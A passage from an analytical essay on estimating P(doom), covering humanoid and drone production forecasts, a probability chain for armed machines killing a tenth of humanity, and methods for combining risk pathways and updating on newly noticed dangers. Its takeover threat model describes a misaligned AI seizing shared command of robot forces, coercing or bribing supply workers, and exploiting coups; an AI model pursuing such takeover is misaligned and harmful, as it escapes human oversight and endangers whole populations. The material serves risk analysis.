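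Denain and Rivière also consider a sudden surge in demand at the end of 2027, caused by robots becoming able to do most manual work. In the most comparable past cases, such as tank production in the Second World War, such a shock multiplied the yearly growth factor by 1.4 to 2.2. New factories take six to nine months to build in China if funding is unlimited, and two years or more in most Western countries. The scarcest parts are high-precision reducers, the gears that let a small motor lift a heavy limb. Current supply would be enough for about 500,000 humanoids a year. On this basis, they consider 5 to 10 million humanoids a year plausible by the end of 2030, and 100 to 200 million drones achievable.

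Their estimate leaves out robots that build more robots. *The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025) tentatively suggests that a self-replicating robot workforce could double in about a year, whereas the latest doubling of the world's robots took six years. In *How quickly could robots scale up?*, Todd thinks production could reach a billion within five years if the software becomes good enough and car factories switch to making robots, though he says it could take much longer. To reach a billion in five years, production would have to grow ninefold every year from its 2025 level. American synthetic rubber, the fastest wartime case that Denain and Rivière list, grew less than fivefold a year.

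Making a billion humanoids a year by 2050 is much easier. That is about 16 doublings from 16,000, so production that doubled every year would get there in 2041. Keeping up that pace for so long would be difficult. Production now doubles every six months, but Denain and Rivière doubt that this rate is a reliable guide to future growth, because most current buyers want humanoids for research or publicity.

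### Command, supply and opposition

For robots to carry out mass killing, one person, group or AI system has to command a large share of them, which requires common software or a common chain of command. A billion robots controlled separately by thousands of owners would not meet this condition.

Today's drones have neither. In the first eight months of 2026, Ukraine's defence ministry approved 1,526 new models of weapons and equipment, including many kinds of drones and other unmanned systems, according to UA.News' *Ukraine could produce up to 9 million FPV drones this year* (2026). One malicious software update could not take over all of them. The humanoid market is much more concentrated, with two Chinese companies, AgiBot and Unitree, shipping three quarters of the robots in TechNode's count.

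Many different machines can also depend on one service. In October 2026, the Atlantic Council published an article on what disruptions to Starlink, a commercial satellite network, revealed about Ukraine's military dependence on it. Losing a network disconnects machines but does not point them at new targets. An AI system that directs many kinds of drones would be a more dangerous shared dependency, and armies are working towards one. Britain has signed a deal to use Ukrainian battlefield data to develop AI drone swarms, according to Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry* (2026).

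How autonomous the machines already are also matters, because a human pilot can refuse orders. The forum essay *Militaries are going autonomous but will AI lead to new wars* reports that the war in Ukraine had not yet produced a fully autonomous battlefield, but that people were pursuing one. It quotes Fedorov: "We strive for full autonomy."

The force would then need fuel, parts and repairs from people who might not want to help. Cotra guesses that AI today depends on the work of tens of millions of people, and she thinks it more likely than not that the number will reach zero within ten years. Lee puts the chance of that happening within twenty years at less than 10%, and his median estimate is fifty years. His main reason is that robots aren't durable enough. A robot can't replace a human worker if it has to go back to the factory every week because a motor in its elbow has worn out. He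 also points out that much of the skill in a chip factory exists only in the heads of its staff. Cotra replies that AI companies have strong commercial reasons to train systems on that work. A takeover wouldn't require the number to reach zero, because an AI or a dictator could threaten or bribe the workers once a few thousand were enough.

Finally, opposing forces have to fail. In Ukraine, drones have often helped the defender. Yegor Firsov, a Ukrainian soldier and former member of parliament, told UA.News that Russian assault groups had shrunk from dozens of people to a few because drones watch the front so closely. Two armies with separate software can hold each other back. If one attacker controlled the machines on both sides, little would stop it. Shared command therefore makes the third and fourth conditions easier to meet.

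### A chain to 2050

The next table gives estimates of the chance that somebody or some AI system uses armed machines to kill more than a tenth of humanity by the end of 2050. It covers misaligned takeovers and coups. Each probability assumes the earlier steps have happened, and the values are illustrative.

| Step | Probability | Plausible range | Total if only this step changes |
|---|---|---|---|
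| Enough capable armed machines exist | 0.5 | 0.2 to 0.9 | 0.08% to 0.36% |
| One person, group or AI commands enough of them | 0.2 | 0.02 to 0.5 | 0.02% to 0.5% |
| The commander turns them on whole populations | 0.1 | 0.01 to 0.5 | 0.02% to 1% |
| Supplies last and defenders fail, so that a tenth of people die | 0.2 | 0.05 to 0.5 | 0.05% to 0.5% |

The central values multiply to 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.002, or 0.2%. Doubling any one of them doubles the total, so the step with the widest plausible range matters most. That step is the commander's willingness to kill, which can change the total by a factor of fifty, followed by shared command. The number of machines has the best data and matters least. Becoming certain that there would be enough machines should only raise the estimate from 0.2% to 0.4%. The total is 0.0002% with every step at its low value and 11% with every step at its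 high value. Few people would defend either extreme, but even slight caution at each step tends to make the total too low.

The 0.1 for willingness is an average over very different commanders. Suppose that, of the 0.2 for shared command, 0.15 is for command by people and 0.05 for command by a misaligned AI. If people would use the machines against whole populations 4% of the time and the AI would do so 28% of the time, the average is still 10%, and the AI accounts for 0.14 of the 0.2 percentage points. Someone who already has an estimate for superintelligence has probably counted those 0.14 points there, which leaves 0.06 points for coups.

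The division between coups and AI takeovers isn't always clear. A reader of *AI-enabled coups* argued that people attempting such a coup would make it very easy for a misaligned AI to take power for itself, because they would have to trust the AI to carry out the coup and could not easily use other people to keep it in check. Since catastrophes are classified here by what started them, this would still count as a coup, and it is a reason to set the 4% higher.

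Counting permanent disempowerment as doom, even if nobody is killed, changes the estimate much more. If a quarter of the cases of shared command lead to permanent rule over everyone, the probability is 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.25, or 2.5%, more than twelve times the figure for mass death.

War between states needs its own estimate, because opposing robot fleets have different commanders. Someone might give a 10% chance to a war between major powers by 2050, expect automated escalation to cause one in twenty such wars, and expect one in twenty of the wars it causes to kill a tenth of humanity. That adds 0.025 percentage points. The drones would have started the war, but most of the victims would probably die from nuclear weapons or hunger.

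### Why the deadline matters more than for pandemics

Someone could start a pandemic this year, but no number of determined attackers could kill a tenth of humanity with today's robots. The next table gives values for the same chain by deadline. The last row takes the middle case for pandemics and keeps its yearly risk constant from January 2027.

| | By end of 2030 | By end of 2050 | By end of 2100 |
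|---|---|---|---|
| Enough machines | 0.02 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Shared command | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Turned on populations | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| A tenth of people die | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| **Robot forces** | 0.0005% | 0.2% | 1.1% |
| **Engineered pandemic, middle case** | 0.024% | 0.14% | 0.44% |

Moving the deadline from 2030 to 2100 raises the pandemic figure about 18-fold, only because there are more years in which an attack could happen. It raises the robot figure about 2,000-fold, because three of the four conditions also become easier to meet. Robots are therefore about a fiftieth as dangerous as pandemics up to 2030, but more than twice as dangerous up to 2100. A person who moves the deadline should estimate each condition again. Converting a 2050 figure into a yearly rate is tolerable for pandemics, but for robots it would give 0.03% by 2030, which is about 70 times too high.

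Faster AI progress would only partly shorten the wait for a robot force. The Forecasting Research Institute asked experts to imagine that AI could match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks by 2030. In that scenario, their median probability of an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of people was 1% by 2030 and 10% by 2100, compared with 0.08% and 2% if progress is slow. These figures cover every pathway, not just robot forces. Even perfect software would have few robots to control in 2030, because robot factories would only just have begun to expand.

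Smaller incidents will probably come much sooner. The same experts gave a 62% chance that AI causes an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. Forecasters most often expected the cause to be errors in critical infrastructure or a cyberattack, followed by autonomous or AI-assisted military systems. An event of that size caused by military systems would show that such weapons can fail badly, but it would be weak evidence about shared command.

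### Would a capable AI need a ready-made army?

Some people who worry about superintelligence think drone armies hardly affect P(doom). An AI able to defeat humanity could build its own machines and persuade or pay people to help it in the meantime, so existing armies would help it only a little. They add that military drone software is mostly for steady flight and recognising tanks, while the leading AI companies are trying to build general intelligence. In their view, the outcome depends on whether developers get enough chances to notice and correct a dangerous system's faults, which has little to do with the number of drones.

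The opposing view is that ready-made robot forces would let AI take over sooner. Davidson and Hadshar observe that many routes to AI takeover involve AI controlling new physical infrastructure, so AI could overthrow humanity sooner if industry grows quickly. Robot forces that already existed would remove part of the wait for that infrastructure. They would also let a less capable system succeed, since taking over an army's command software is easier than secretly building an army.

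Which side is right depends on how capable the AI is. Suppose there is a 1% chance by 2050 that a vastly superior misaligned AI tries to kill a tenth of humanity, and that existing robot forces raise its chance of success from 90% to 92%. The robots then add 0.02 percentage points to the overall risk. Suppose there is also a 2% chance that a much weaker system tries, and that robot forces raise its chance of success from 1% to 6%. That adds another 0.1 points. The sceptics are right about the first system, but most of the added risk comes from the second. A person can fairly ignore the second system if they expect AI to go from controllable to unstoppable within weeks, but not if they expect the change to take years.

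The sceptics' argument also doesn't reach coups, because coup leaders, like terrorists, can do only what their machines allow.

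## Combining the pathways into one total

P(doom) is the probability that at least one pathway, such as a pandemic or a robot force, reaches the endpoint by the deadline. If the pathways' separate probabilities are small, their sum is very close to P(doom), as long as no catastrophe is counted twice.

### The chance that at least one happens

Take 1,000 worlds like this one, and let the endpoint be the death of more than 10% of people by 2050. A misaligned AI causes a catastrophe on that scale in 40 of the worlds, and people with AI tools cause a pandemic on that scale in 10. If three worlds suffer both, adding 40 and 10 counts those three twice, so the number of worlds with at least one catastrophe is 40 + 10 − 3, or 47. In general,

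P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B)

Mathematicians call this rule inclusion and exclusion. It works for longer lists too, but the correction needs a term for every combination of pathways, which means 26 terms for a list of five. It is easier to find the probability that nothing happens and subtract it from 100%. If the pathways are independent, meaning that one of them happening doesn't change the probability of the others, the chances of escaping each one multiply:

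P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

Even if the pathways aren't independent, the total can't be lower than the largest entry, because every world with that catastrophe has at least one catastrophe. It also can't be higher than the sum of the entries, because adding them counts every world with a catastrophe at least once.

Suppose someone assigns 4% to misaligned AI and 1% each to pandemics that people start, robot forces that people command, infrastructure failures and the residual. The next table combines these probabilities, first as given and then with each multiplied by ten.

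| Entries | Lowest possible total (full overlap) | Total if independent | Highest possible total (no overlap) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4%, 1%, 1%, 1%, 1% | 4% | 7.8% | 8% |
| 40%, 10%, 10%, 10%, 10% | 40% | 61% | 80% |

For the small entries, adding and using the product formula give totals that differ by 0.2 percentage points, far less than the uncertainty in the 4%, so either method works. The difference is small because it consists of products of small numbers, such as 4% × 1% = 0.04%. With the larger entries the difference is 19 points, so people with a high P(doom) shouldn't simply add.

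A total of 4% is possible for the first list but hard to believe. It would mean, for example, that terrorists cause a huge pandemic only in worlds where a misaligned AI also kills a tenth of humanity. Entries that overlap that much usually describe the same events.

### One catastrophe under two names

Suppose half of the 4% for misaligned AI covers cases in which the AI uses a pathogen, and the person also lists "engineered pandemic" at 3%, with 2 percentage points of that covering the same cases. The two entries add up to 7%, but the correct total is 4% + 3% − 2%, or 5%.

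The product formula doesn't solve this problem. It gives 6.9%, just 0.12 points less than adding, because it removes only the overlap that two unrelated events would have. The actual overlap is 2 points, about 17 times as large, because in those worlds the AI takeover and the pandemic are a single event.

Noah Smith gave Shapira two leading scenarios, a virus made on a person's orders and one made through a misunderstanding. Someone who listed "misuse", "rogue agents" and "engineered viruses" as separate pathways would likewise count both scenarios twice. The grid of initiators and means prevents this by putting each catastrophe in one cell. With any other list, a person can check for overlap by writing a headline for a typical catastrophe under each entry and seeing whether it also fits another entry.

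Many published lists would fail this check because their categories overlap. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes overviews that sort the risks into two to four categories, and calls the choice of categories fairly subjective. One overview uses malicious use, an AI race, organisational risks and rogue AIs. If a careless company rushed out a rogue AI to beat a competitor, the result would fit the last three. It would be a mistake to take a probability for each category from a different author and add them up, because the same outcome could be counted more than once.

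### When one catastrophe prevents or triggers another

A pandemic that brought down civilisation in 2035 would also stop the chip factories, so nobody would build the superintelligence that might have killed people in 2045. The effect on the total depends on what the person meant by the entry for superintelligence.

They may have meant the plain probability that a superintelligence causes a catastrophe by 2050. That figure already leaves out the worlds in which a pandemic came first, so the two entries don't overlap and simply add. But they may have meant the probability if no pandemic comes first. In that case it applies only to the worlds without a pandemic, and the total is

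P(A or B) = P(A) + (1 − P(A)) × P(B given not A)

The product formula doesn't require the pathways to be independent if each probability assumes that none of the pathways earlier in the list happened. Most people probably make this assumption without noticing, since they don't imagine an already ruined world when they estimate the danger from superintelligence. The product formula is therefore a good default once the person has removed any double counting.

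One catastrophe can also set off another. If two countries attack each other's power grids and one of them then releases a virus, the whole sequence counts once, as a war. A harder case is a pandemic that kills 6% of people and leaves too few workers to distribute food, so that another 5% starve. Neither part alone reaches the 10% threshold, so if the person considered each danger separately, no entry covers this case, and the true total could be higher than the sum of the list.

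*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) describes how disruptions that people could manage one at a time could do more damage together, because they also weaken people's ability to respond. It doesn't claim that this is more likely than a single enormous blow. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) notes that risk assessments often analyse pathways one at a time, which makes such combinations easy to miss. These combinations belong in the residual, so someone who set it by thinking only about unknown technologies should probably raise it a little.

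### Causes that several pathways share

The probabilities of two pathways can also rise and fall together because the pathways share a cause, even if neither affects the other. The speed of AI progress is probably the most important shared cause. If progress is fast, developers have less time to learn how to control their systems, terrorists get more capable tools sooner, and governments have less time to prepare for either threat.

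The law of total probability brings such a cause into the calculation. It says that the overall probability of an event is its average across the possible cases, weighted by how likely each case is:

P(A) = P(fast) × P(A given fast) + P(slow) × P(A given slow)

The next table applies this to the list that began with 4%. The person starts with a 20% chance of fast progress, and the pathways are independent within each case.

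| | If progress is fast | If progress is slow | Overall, with a 20% chance of fast progress | Overall, with a 50% chance of fast progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned AI | 16% | 1% | 4% | 8.5% |
| Each of the other four entries | 3% | 0.5% | 1% | 1.75% |
| **At least one** | 25.6% | 3.0% | 7.5% | 14.3% |

With a 20% chance of fast progress, the entries stay the same but the total falls slightly, from 7.8% to 7.5%, because catastrophes are concentrated in the worlds with fast progress and more of them happen in the same world. The shared cause makes almost no difference to a single estimate.

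It matters much more when the person revises the estimate. If new evidence raises the chance of fast progress from 20% to 50%, every entry goes up and the total nearly doubles, to 14.3%. Changing only the entry for misaligned AI would give a total of about 12%. The Forecasting Research Institute's questions about fast and slow progress are useful here because they let a reader change the weights without re-estimating everything.

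When two pathways share a cause, evidence about one is also evidence about the other. In the table, four fifths of the risk from misaligned AI comes from fast progress. Learning that such a catastrophe was coming would therefore raise the chance of fast progress from 20% to 80%, which would raise the chance of a pandemic started by people from 1% to 2.5%. A near miss would have a similar but weaker effect.

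Other causes make one pathway more likely and another less likely. AI systems that always obey are useful to terrorists and coup leaders, but they don't seize power for themselves. Suppose there is an even chance that advanced AI turns out to be obedient. If it is, misuse has a 6% chance of causing a catastrophe and misalignment has none. If it isn't, misalignment has an 8% chance and misuse has none. The entries are then 3% for misuse and 4% for misalignment, and the total is exactly 7% because the two catastrophes can't both happen.

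Evidence about whether AI will obey changes these two entries a lot but the total only a little. The total would be 6% if AI were certain to obey and 8% if it were certain not to. Signs of disobedience lower the total for Smith, who gives misalignment very little probability, but they should raise it for someone who thinks misalignment is the larger danger.

### Working backwards from Smith's total

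The product formula can also be run in reverse, to find out how much probability a revision gives to new routes:

probability of the new routes = (new total − old total) / (1 − old total)

Smith's estimate for the collapse of civilisation went from about 1% to about 10%. If 10% is his new total, the routes he newly credits must carry 0.09/0.99, or about 9.1%, on their own. The exact figure hardly depends on how the old and new routes are related. It would be 9% if they never happened in the same world, and 10% if every collapse due to a superintelligence happened in a world where the new routes also caused one. (If Smith meant the 10% for genie-like AI alone, the new routes carry all of it.)

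By this calculation, Smith's tenfold rise in P(doom) implies that viruses, robot armies and misunderstood instructions together have about a 9.1% chance of bringing down civilisation. The earlier illustrative estimates for the death of a tenth of humanity by 2050 were 0.75% for pandemics and less than 0.1% for robot forces in coups and wars. Their sum is about an eleventh of Smith's figure. Smith gave no deadline, so some of his 9.1% may lie after 2050, which would narrow the gap. But collapse is probably harder to cause than the death of a tenth of humanity, which would widen it.

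The starting point also matters. Someone who moves from 30% to 40% adds only one percentage point more than Smith did, but must give the new routes a 14% chance (0.10/0.70) of causing doom, because those routes can add to the total only in worlds where the old ones don't.

### A panel of 272 experts

A survey by researchers at MIT, the University of Queensland and elsewhere shows how much a total can depend on overlap. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts about 24 areas of AI risk, including fraud, job losses, weapons and misalignment. The experts answered anonymously over several rounds and could change their answers after reading one another's answers and reasons (the Delphi method). For each area they knew about, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how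 likely they thought each was by September 2030. Assuming organisations and governments took no extra precautions, the experts gave catastrophic harm an average probability of at least 10% in 18 of the 24 areas.

The chance of at least one catastrophe depends on how much the areas overlap. With exactly a 10% chance of catastrophe in each of the 18 areas, the total is 85% if the areas are independent (1 − 0.9¹⁸) and 10% if they overlap completely. Adding the chances gives 180%, which can't be a probability. Saeri and colleagues warn readers not to infer a high probability of at least one catastrophe, because they didn't ask about it and the outcomes are probably correlated.

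Their detailed results raise the lower limit somewhat. The area with the highest average, AI systems with dangerous capabilities, was at 21.5%, so the chance of at least one catastrophe should be at least about that high. (The limit is only approximate because different experts rated different areas, with between 34 and 163 people answering for each.)

The experts' views probably imply a total well below 85%, because the areas overlap so much. Weapons and cyberattacks averaged 21.0%, and the researchers acknowledge that an AI that helps someone make a bioweapon could belong both there and under dangerous capabilities. Treating these two areas as independent gives a combined 38%, but if they mostly describe the same disasters, the answer is closer to 22%. Competition between AI developers, at 16.6%, makes disasters more likely. A race harms few people until somebody releases a dangerous system,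 and the resulting disaster would usually fit another area too. Sienicki and Sienicki similarly observe that competitive pressure often works through other mechanisms instead of starting a catastrophe by itself.

The survey also set its threshold for catastrophe far below doom. It counts harm as catastrophic if it kills more than a million people, causes financial losses of at least $100 billion, or causes a global loss of privacy. According to MIT FutureTech, which published the full scale, experts had to use the highest level if several types of harm were possible, so a $100 billion loss that killed nobody would qualify. Even the threshold for deaths is about 800 times lower than a tenth of humanity. The researchers note that forecasting tournaments with a threshold of 800 million deaths produced estimates of only 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030.

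None of the panel's percentages should therefore be copied directly into a P(doom) list. The survey is more useful as evidence about shared causes. When the experts imagined that organisations and governments took practical, cost-effective precautions, their average estimates fell to 12% for dangerous capabilities, to 12% for weapons and cyberattacks, and from 17% to 9% for misalignment. Saeri and colleagues note that one AI model can assist with cyberattacks, disinformation and weapons, so safeguards on that model can reduce several risks at once. A person who becomes more optimistic about such safeguards should lower several entries together.

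### Published models of the pathways

*A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (Barrett and Baum, 2016) presents a fault tree, the oldest of three models that try to set out the pathways formally. It covers a single route, in which an AI repeatedly improves itself until it is far more intelligent than people and takes control. At an OR junction in the tree, any one of the events below is enough, so the person uses the rule for "at least one". At an AND junction, all of them must happen, so the person multiplies conditional probabilities, as Carlsmith did with his six premises.

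Six conditions must all hold at the top of the tree, including that such an AI is possible, that people build it, and that attempts to contain it fail. Lower down, many of the OR junctions include a residual branch for "other" causes. Barrett and Baum gave no probabilities because they thought too many of them were highly uncertain. At some junctions they were also unsure of the logic and wrote "AND/OR?".

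Uncertainty about whether one failure is enough to cause harm can matter more than the probability assigned to each failure. If two safety measures fail independently, each with a 30% chance, and the AI becomes dangerous only if both fail, the risk is 9%. If it becomes dangerous when either fails, the risk is 51%. Somebody who thinks these two possibilities are equally likely should use the average, 30%.

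Assuming that pathways to catastrophe are independent when they tend to occur together overestimates the total risk, but making the same mistake about safeguards underestimates it, sometimes enormously. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) considers ten safety techniques that each have a 10% chance of failing. If the failures were independent, the chance that all ten fail would be one in ten billion. If they all fail under the same conditions, it stays at 10%.

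Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, offer a model with numbers. They use four probabilities: that transformative AI (AI that does every economically valuable task better than people) arrives in a given period, p₁; that it takes over the important decisions, p₂; that its goals are misaligned from the start, p₃; and that, if its goals are good at first, nobody can correct them when they later turn out to be wrong, p₄. Doom, which here means extinction or permanent disempowerment, can then happen in two ways:

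P(doom) = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ + p₁ × p₂ × (1 − p₃) × p₄

The two terms can be added exactly because an AI can't be both misaligned and well aligned at the start. The factor (1 − p₃) ensures that no case is counted in both terms. The steps don't need to be independent, since each probability is conditional on the steps before it.

Setting all four probabilities to 50% gives a P(doom) of about 19%. Growiec and Prettner also show a case with 100%, 30%, 30% and 50%, which gives about 20%. They chose these inputs as illustrations. Two people with these views would report nearly the same figure but should react very differently to news. If transformative AI arrived tomorrow, p₁ would rise to 100% for the first person, whose P(doom) would double to 37.5% because both routes depend on p₁. The second person's P(doom) would not change, since their p₁ was already 100%.

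Growiec and Prettner say that they leave out accidents and deliberate misuse, so the total risk from AI must be higher than their formula gives. They also assume that AI poses no existential risk unless it becomes transformative and takes over, but Smith's teenager scenario requires neither. A person can therefore use the formula for the misaligned AI entry, but still has to add the risk from the other pathways.

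Sienicki and Sienicki cover more ground, including misuse, organisational failures and competition as well as misalignment. They decline to combine these into one number because the pathways interact. Competition can weaken safeguards, for example, and misuse can involve systems that act on their own. They do give an exact formula for a different division, according to whether a civilisation-scale catastrophe happens along the way:

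P(existential outcome) = P(catastrophe) × P(existential outcome given catastrophe) + P(existential outcome without catastrophe)

The second term covers outcomes without a catastrophe, such as a gradual and permanent loss of human control. The two terms add exactly, however much their causes interact, because every outcome either includes a catastrophe or does not.

This formula can convert the earlier total to another endpoint. If there is an 8% chance that AI kills a tenth of humanity, and a 15% chance that such a catastrophe leads to extinction, permanent collapse or permanent disempowerment, the first term is 1.2%. Someone who also gives 2% to a gradual loss of control gets a total of 3.2% for existential outcomes. Most of that total comes from gradual loss of control, which added nothing to the 8% because it doesn't require anyone to die.

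The 15% share of catastrophes that are permanent can rise even when the world becomes safer. Suppose better vaccines halve the chance of catastrophe, from 8% to 4%, but prevent only disasters from which humanity would have recovered. The permanent share then doubles to 30%, and the first term is still 1.2%. Anyone who lowered the 8% but left the 15% alone would get 0.6% and wrongly conclude that the vaccines had halved the existential risk.

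## Deciding how much of the change is justified

A person who adds new pathways to doom to their list will usually end up with a higher total probability. Part of the rise may come from facts they have learned, part from a danger they had never considered (awareness growth), and part from a change in what they count as doom or how they calculate the total. Each part needs its own justification, so they should separate the three before deciding how much of the rise to keep.

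The 2026 forum post *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why* shows how much a published figure can change because its author adjusts it differently. A year earlier, the author had published a figure of 3.38%. Both times, the author estimated the risk from the arguments alone and then adjusted the result for other considerations. The estimate from the arguments rose only from 37.5% to 42.2%. But in 2025 the author had cut it more than tenfold, partly because AI developers and officials seemed unworried, and now considers that a mistake. The new method gives 60% of the weight to the superforecasters' 0.88% and 40% to the author's own 42.2%.

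Applying the new method to the old estimate gives 0.6 × 0.88% + 0.4 × 37.5%, or 15.5%. About 12 of the 14 points come from the method and only 2 from events during the year, which agrees with the author's account. Dropping a bad adjustment justifies changing the estimate, but it isn't evidence that the world has become more dangerous.

The same recalculation works when definitions differ. Noah Smith's old figure was 0.1% for extinction but about 1% for collapse, so only the 1% is comparable to his new 10%.

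### Why Bayes' rule covers only new evidence

Bayes' rule multiplies old odds by a likelihood ratio, so it needs old odds. Someone who has never thought of a terrorist using AI to make a virus has no old odds for that scenario. The philosophers Steele and Stefánsson explain in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness* that learning a fact moves probability around within a fixed set of possibilities, while awareness growth changes the set. The rule also doesn't apply when a definition changes, because the old and new figures describe different events.

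*Reverse Bayesianism* (Karni and Vierø, 2010) gives a historical example of a danger that people hadn't considered. French doctors in Panama stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants out, and the water bred the mosquitoes that carry yellow fever. The doctors knew about the bowls and the disease, but not that one could lead to the other. A danger that someone has considered and ruled out completely causes similar trouble, because zero odds stay at zero whatever they are multiplied by. In 2023 Smith considered whether a chatbot might teach a terrorist to make a bioweapon, but dismissed the idea. If he had meant a probability of exactly zero, no news about AI agents could have raised it by Bayes' rule. This is a good reason to write 0.01% instead of 0% in an unlikely cell of the grid.

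Facts that a person already knows raise another difficulty, which the philosopher Clark Glymour described in 1980 as the problem of old evidence. Astronomers had known for half a century that Mercury's orbit shifts slightly more than Newton's theory predicts. When Einstein found that general relativity accounted for the extra shift, this seemed to support his theory strongly. But astronomers were already certain of the shift, and by Bayes' rule a fact already certain can't change the probability of anything. Glymour suggested that the support came from discovering the connection between the theory and the fact.

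When Smith defended his 10% to Shapira, he mentioned smallpox among Native Americans, the Black Death and COVID. He knew about all three when he gave his earlier figure of 0.1%, so they can't explain why his estimate rose. They belong in his first estimate of the virus route. He had newly realized that somebody could use AI agents to cause a disease like these.

A forecaster should therefore use old facts only once, when first estimating a new pathway. If someone puts a pathway at 5% with COVID in mind, and then doubles the odds because COVID showed how unprepared governments are, they will get 9.5% by counting COVID twice.

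### Where a new pathway gets its probability

Probabilities must add up to 100%, so any probability given to a new pathway must come from something already on the list. In 1970 the philosopher Abner Shimony supported including a catch-all hypothesis, meaning "something not on this list", and John Earman considered a similar idea in 1992. A new theory then takes its probability from the catch-all, and the probabilities of the other theories stay the same. In a P(doom) estimate, the residual is the catch-all.

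Suppose two people each give 1% to the routes they have named. The first also has a residual of 3%, and the second has none. Both then learn of a new route, which they judge at 5%. The first person decides that 2 points of the residual were for dangers of this kind and moves them to the new route.

| | Named routes | New pathway | Residual | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With a residual, before | 1% | – | 3% | 4% |
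| With a residual, after | 1% | 5% | 1% | **7%** |
| No residual, before | 1% | – | – | 1% |
| No residual, after | 1% | 5% | – | **6%** |

The two now agree about the new pathway, but the first person's odds have risen 1.8-fold and the second's 6.3-fold. The second person's odds rose more because they had assumed their list was complete.

Strictly, a catch-all would allow even less. If the first person had learned nothing about the world and had only named part of the residual, the new pathway could get at most 3% and the total should have stayed at 4%. The rise to 7% is therefore justified only if the person also gained some evidence along with the idea or had set the residual too low. Both are legitimate reasons, but the person should know which one they are relying on.

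The 1% left in the catch-all may also be too low. Someone who has just found a 5% pathway they had missed has some reason to think that they miss large ones. Steele and Stefánsson mention a model by the economists Grant and Quiggin that sets the catch-all according to how often a person has failed to think of things in the past. Restoring the catch-all to 3% would make the total 9%. But there is now one fewer pathway left to find, so the best figure is probably between 7% and 9%.

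Philosophers disagree about catch-alls. Steele and Stefánsson doubt that a person can make sense of "everything else" without some idea of the full set of possibilities, and they don't think rationality requires anyone to try. In *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, de Canson (2024) replies that catch-alls are not defective and that ordinary Bayesianism handles awareness growth well. Steele and Stefánsson's objection has less force for P(doom) than for scientific theories, because "AI kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2050 in some way I haven't listed" describes an event that people could recognise if it happened, even though nobody can describe the route in advance. It's much harder to decide how probable that event is.

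Karni and Vierø offer a rule that doesn't need a catch-all. When a new possibility appears, the old ones all give up the same fraction of their probability, so the ratios between them stay the same. They call this reverse Bayesianism, because ordinary updating removes possibilities and theirs adds them. Chakravarty, Kelsey and Teitelbaum (2021), in *Reverse Bayesianism and Act Independence*, write out the arithmetic. If the new possibility has probability δ,

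new probability of an old possibility = (1 − δ) × old probability

For the person with no residual, δ is 5%. The named routes fall from 1% to 0.95%, "no catastrophe" falls from 99% to 94.05%, and the total probability of catastrophe is 5.95%. The product formula for independent pathways gives the same answer.

The rule doesn't determine δ, the probability given to the new pathway. Karni and Vierø admit this and reply that ordinary Bayesianism doesn't provide starting probabilities either. A forecaster can therefore use the rule to make room for a new pathway, but not to justify the probability they give it. The forecaster also shouldn't apply the rule to a list with a residual category, where it would give 0.95 × 4% + 5%, or 8.8%. That is too high if the residual already covered part of the pathway.

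### The singer and the coin

Mahtani (2020) uses two stories in *Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes* to show that a person's old probabilities can't determine how a new possibility should change those probabilities.

In the first case, you are staying with Bob, who rents a room in his landlord's flat. You hear singing in the shower and think Bob and the landlord are equally likely to be the singer. Then it occurs to you that there might be a second tenant. This should raise your probability that the singer is a tenant and lower your probability that it is the landlord.

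In the second example, somebody is about to toss a fair coin. You give heads and tails a 50% chance each, and you think the tails side always shows a lion. Then you realise that on some coins it shows Stonehenge. The chance of tails should stay at 50%, and only the chance of seeing a lion should fall.

Both stories have the same probabilities before the new idea is introduced, but the right responses to it differ. Reverse Bayesianism can't yield both responses, and Mahtani sees no plausible way to restrict it so that it does.

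Whether a newly noticed pathway to doom should raise a person's total probability depends on how they reached that total. If they added up individual routes and missed this one, the total should rise. Smith's 1% came from thinking about a single route, so he was right to add to it. If they took their total from a survey that asked about AI catastrophes of every kind, they have learned more about what the total contains but have no reason to raise it. The same is true if they learn of a new weapon a superintelligence could use when they already expected it to find some way to win.

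Many people can't remember how they arrived at their old figure, but Mahtani's answer to the puzzle suggests a test. Mahtani thinks people have attitudes even towards possibilities they have never consciously considered, and that their surprise on learning of one would reveal these attitudes. You would hardly be surprised to hear of another tenant on a first visit to what looks like shared accommodation, but you would be astonished to hear of one in a small flat you had visited for years. A forecaster can likewise imagine hearing, the day before they thought of the new pathway, that it had just killed a tenth of humanity. If they would have found this terrible but no more surprising than the other disasters they feared, their old total probably included some allowance for the pathway.

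Steele and Stefánsson also object that a new possibility can change the relative probabilities of the old ones. In one of their examples, you see your partner go into your best friend's house on an evening when your partner claimed to be working late, and you conclude that they are having an affair. Another friend then suggests that they might be planning your surprise party. You now think an affair less likely relative to an ordinary friendship, although reverse Bayesianism would keep that ratio fixed. Similarly, someone with a P(doom) list who realises that a terrorist could order a virus from an automated laboratory may also notice that a misaligned AI could do so. They should then raise the probability of the existing entry for misaligned AI as well as adding one for terrorism.

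Some philosophers try to defend the rule by splitting the process in two. Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, argues that a person should first work out how their set of possibilities has changed and only then assign probabilities. *Unforeseen Evidence* (2019) separates becoming aware of something from learning that it is true or likely, and notes that becoming aware can itself be informative. Someone who thinks of a pathway on their own has learned very little about the world, but if they hear of it from a government laboratory's warning, the warning is also evidence. Steele and Stefánsson consider such splits artificial, because in their examples the new idea and the change of mind occur together.

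Pettigrew writes that philosophers still have no satisfactory account of how awareness growth should change probabilities. But forecasters can already use the order of steps Roussos recommends. It is sensible whichever theory is right, because most of the errors come from assigning a number before deciding what the old total covered.

### Changes a person can see coming

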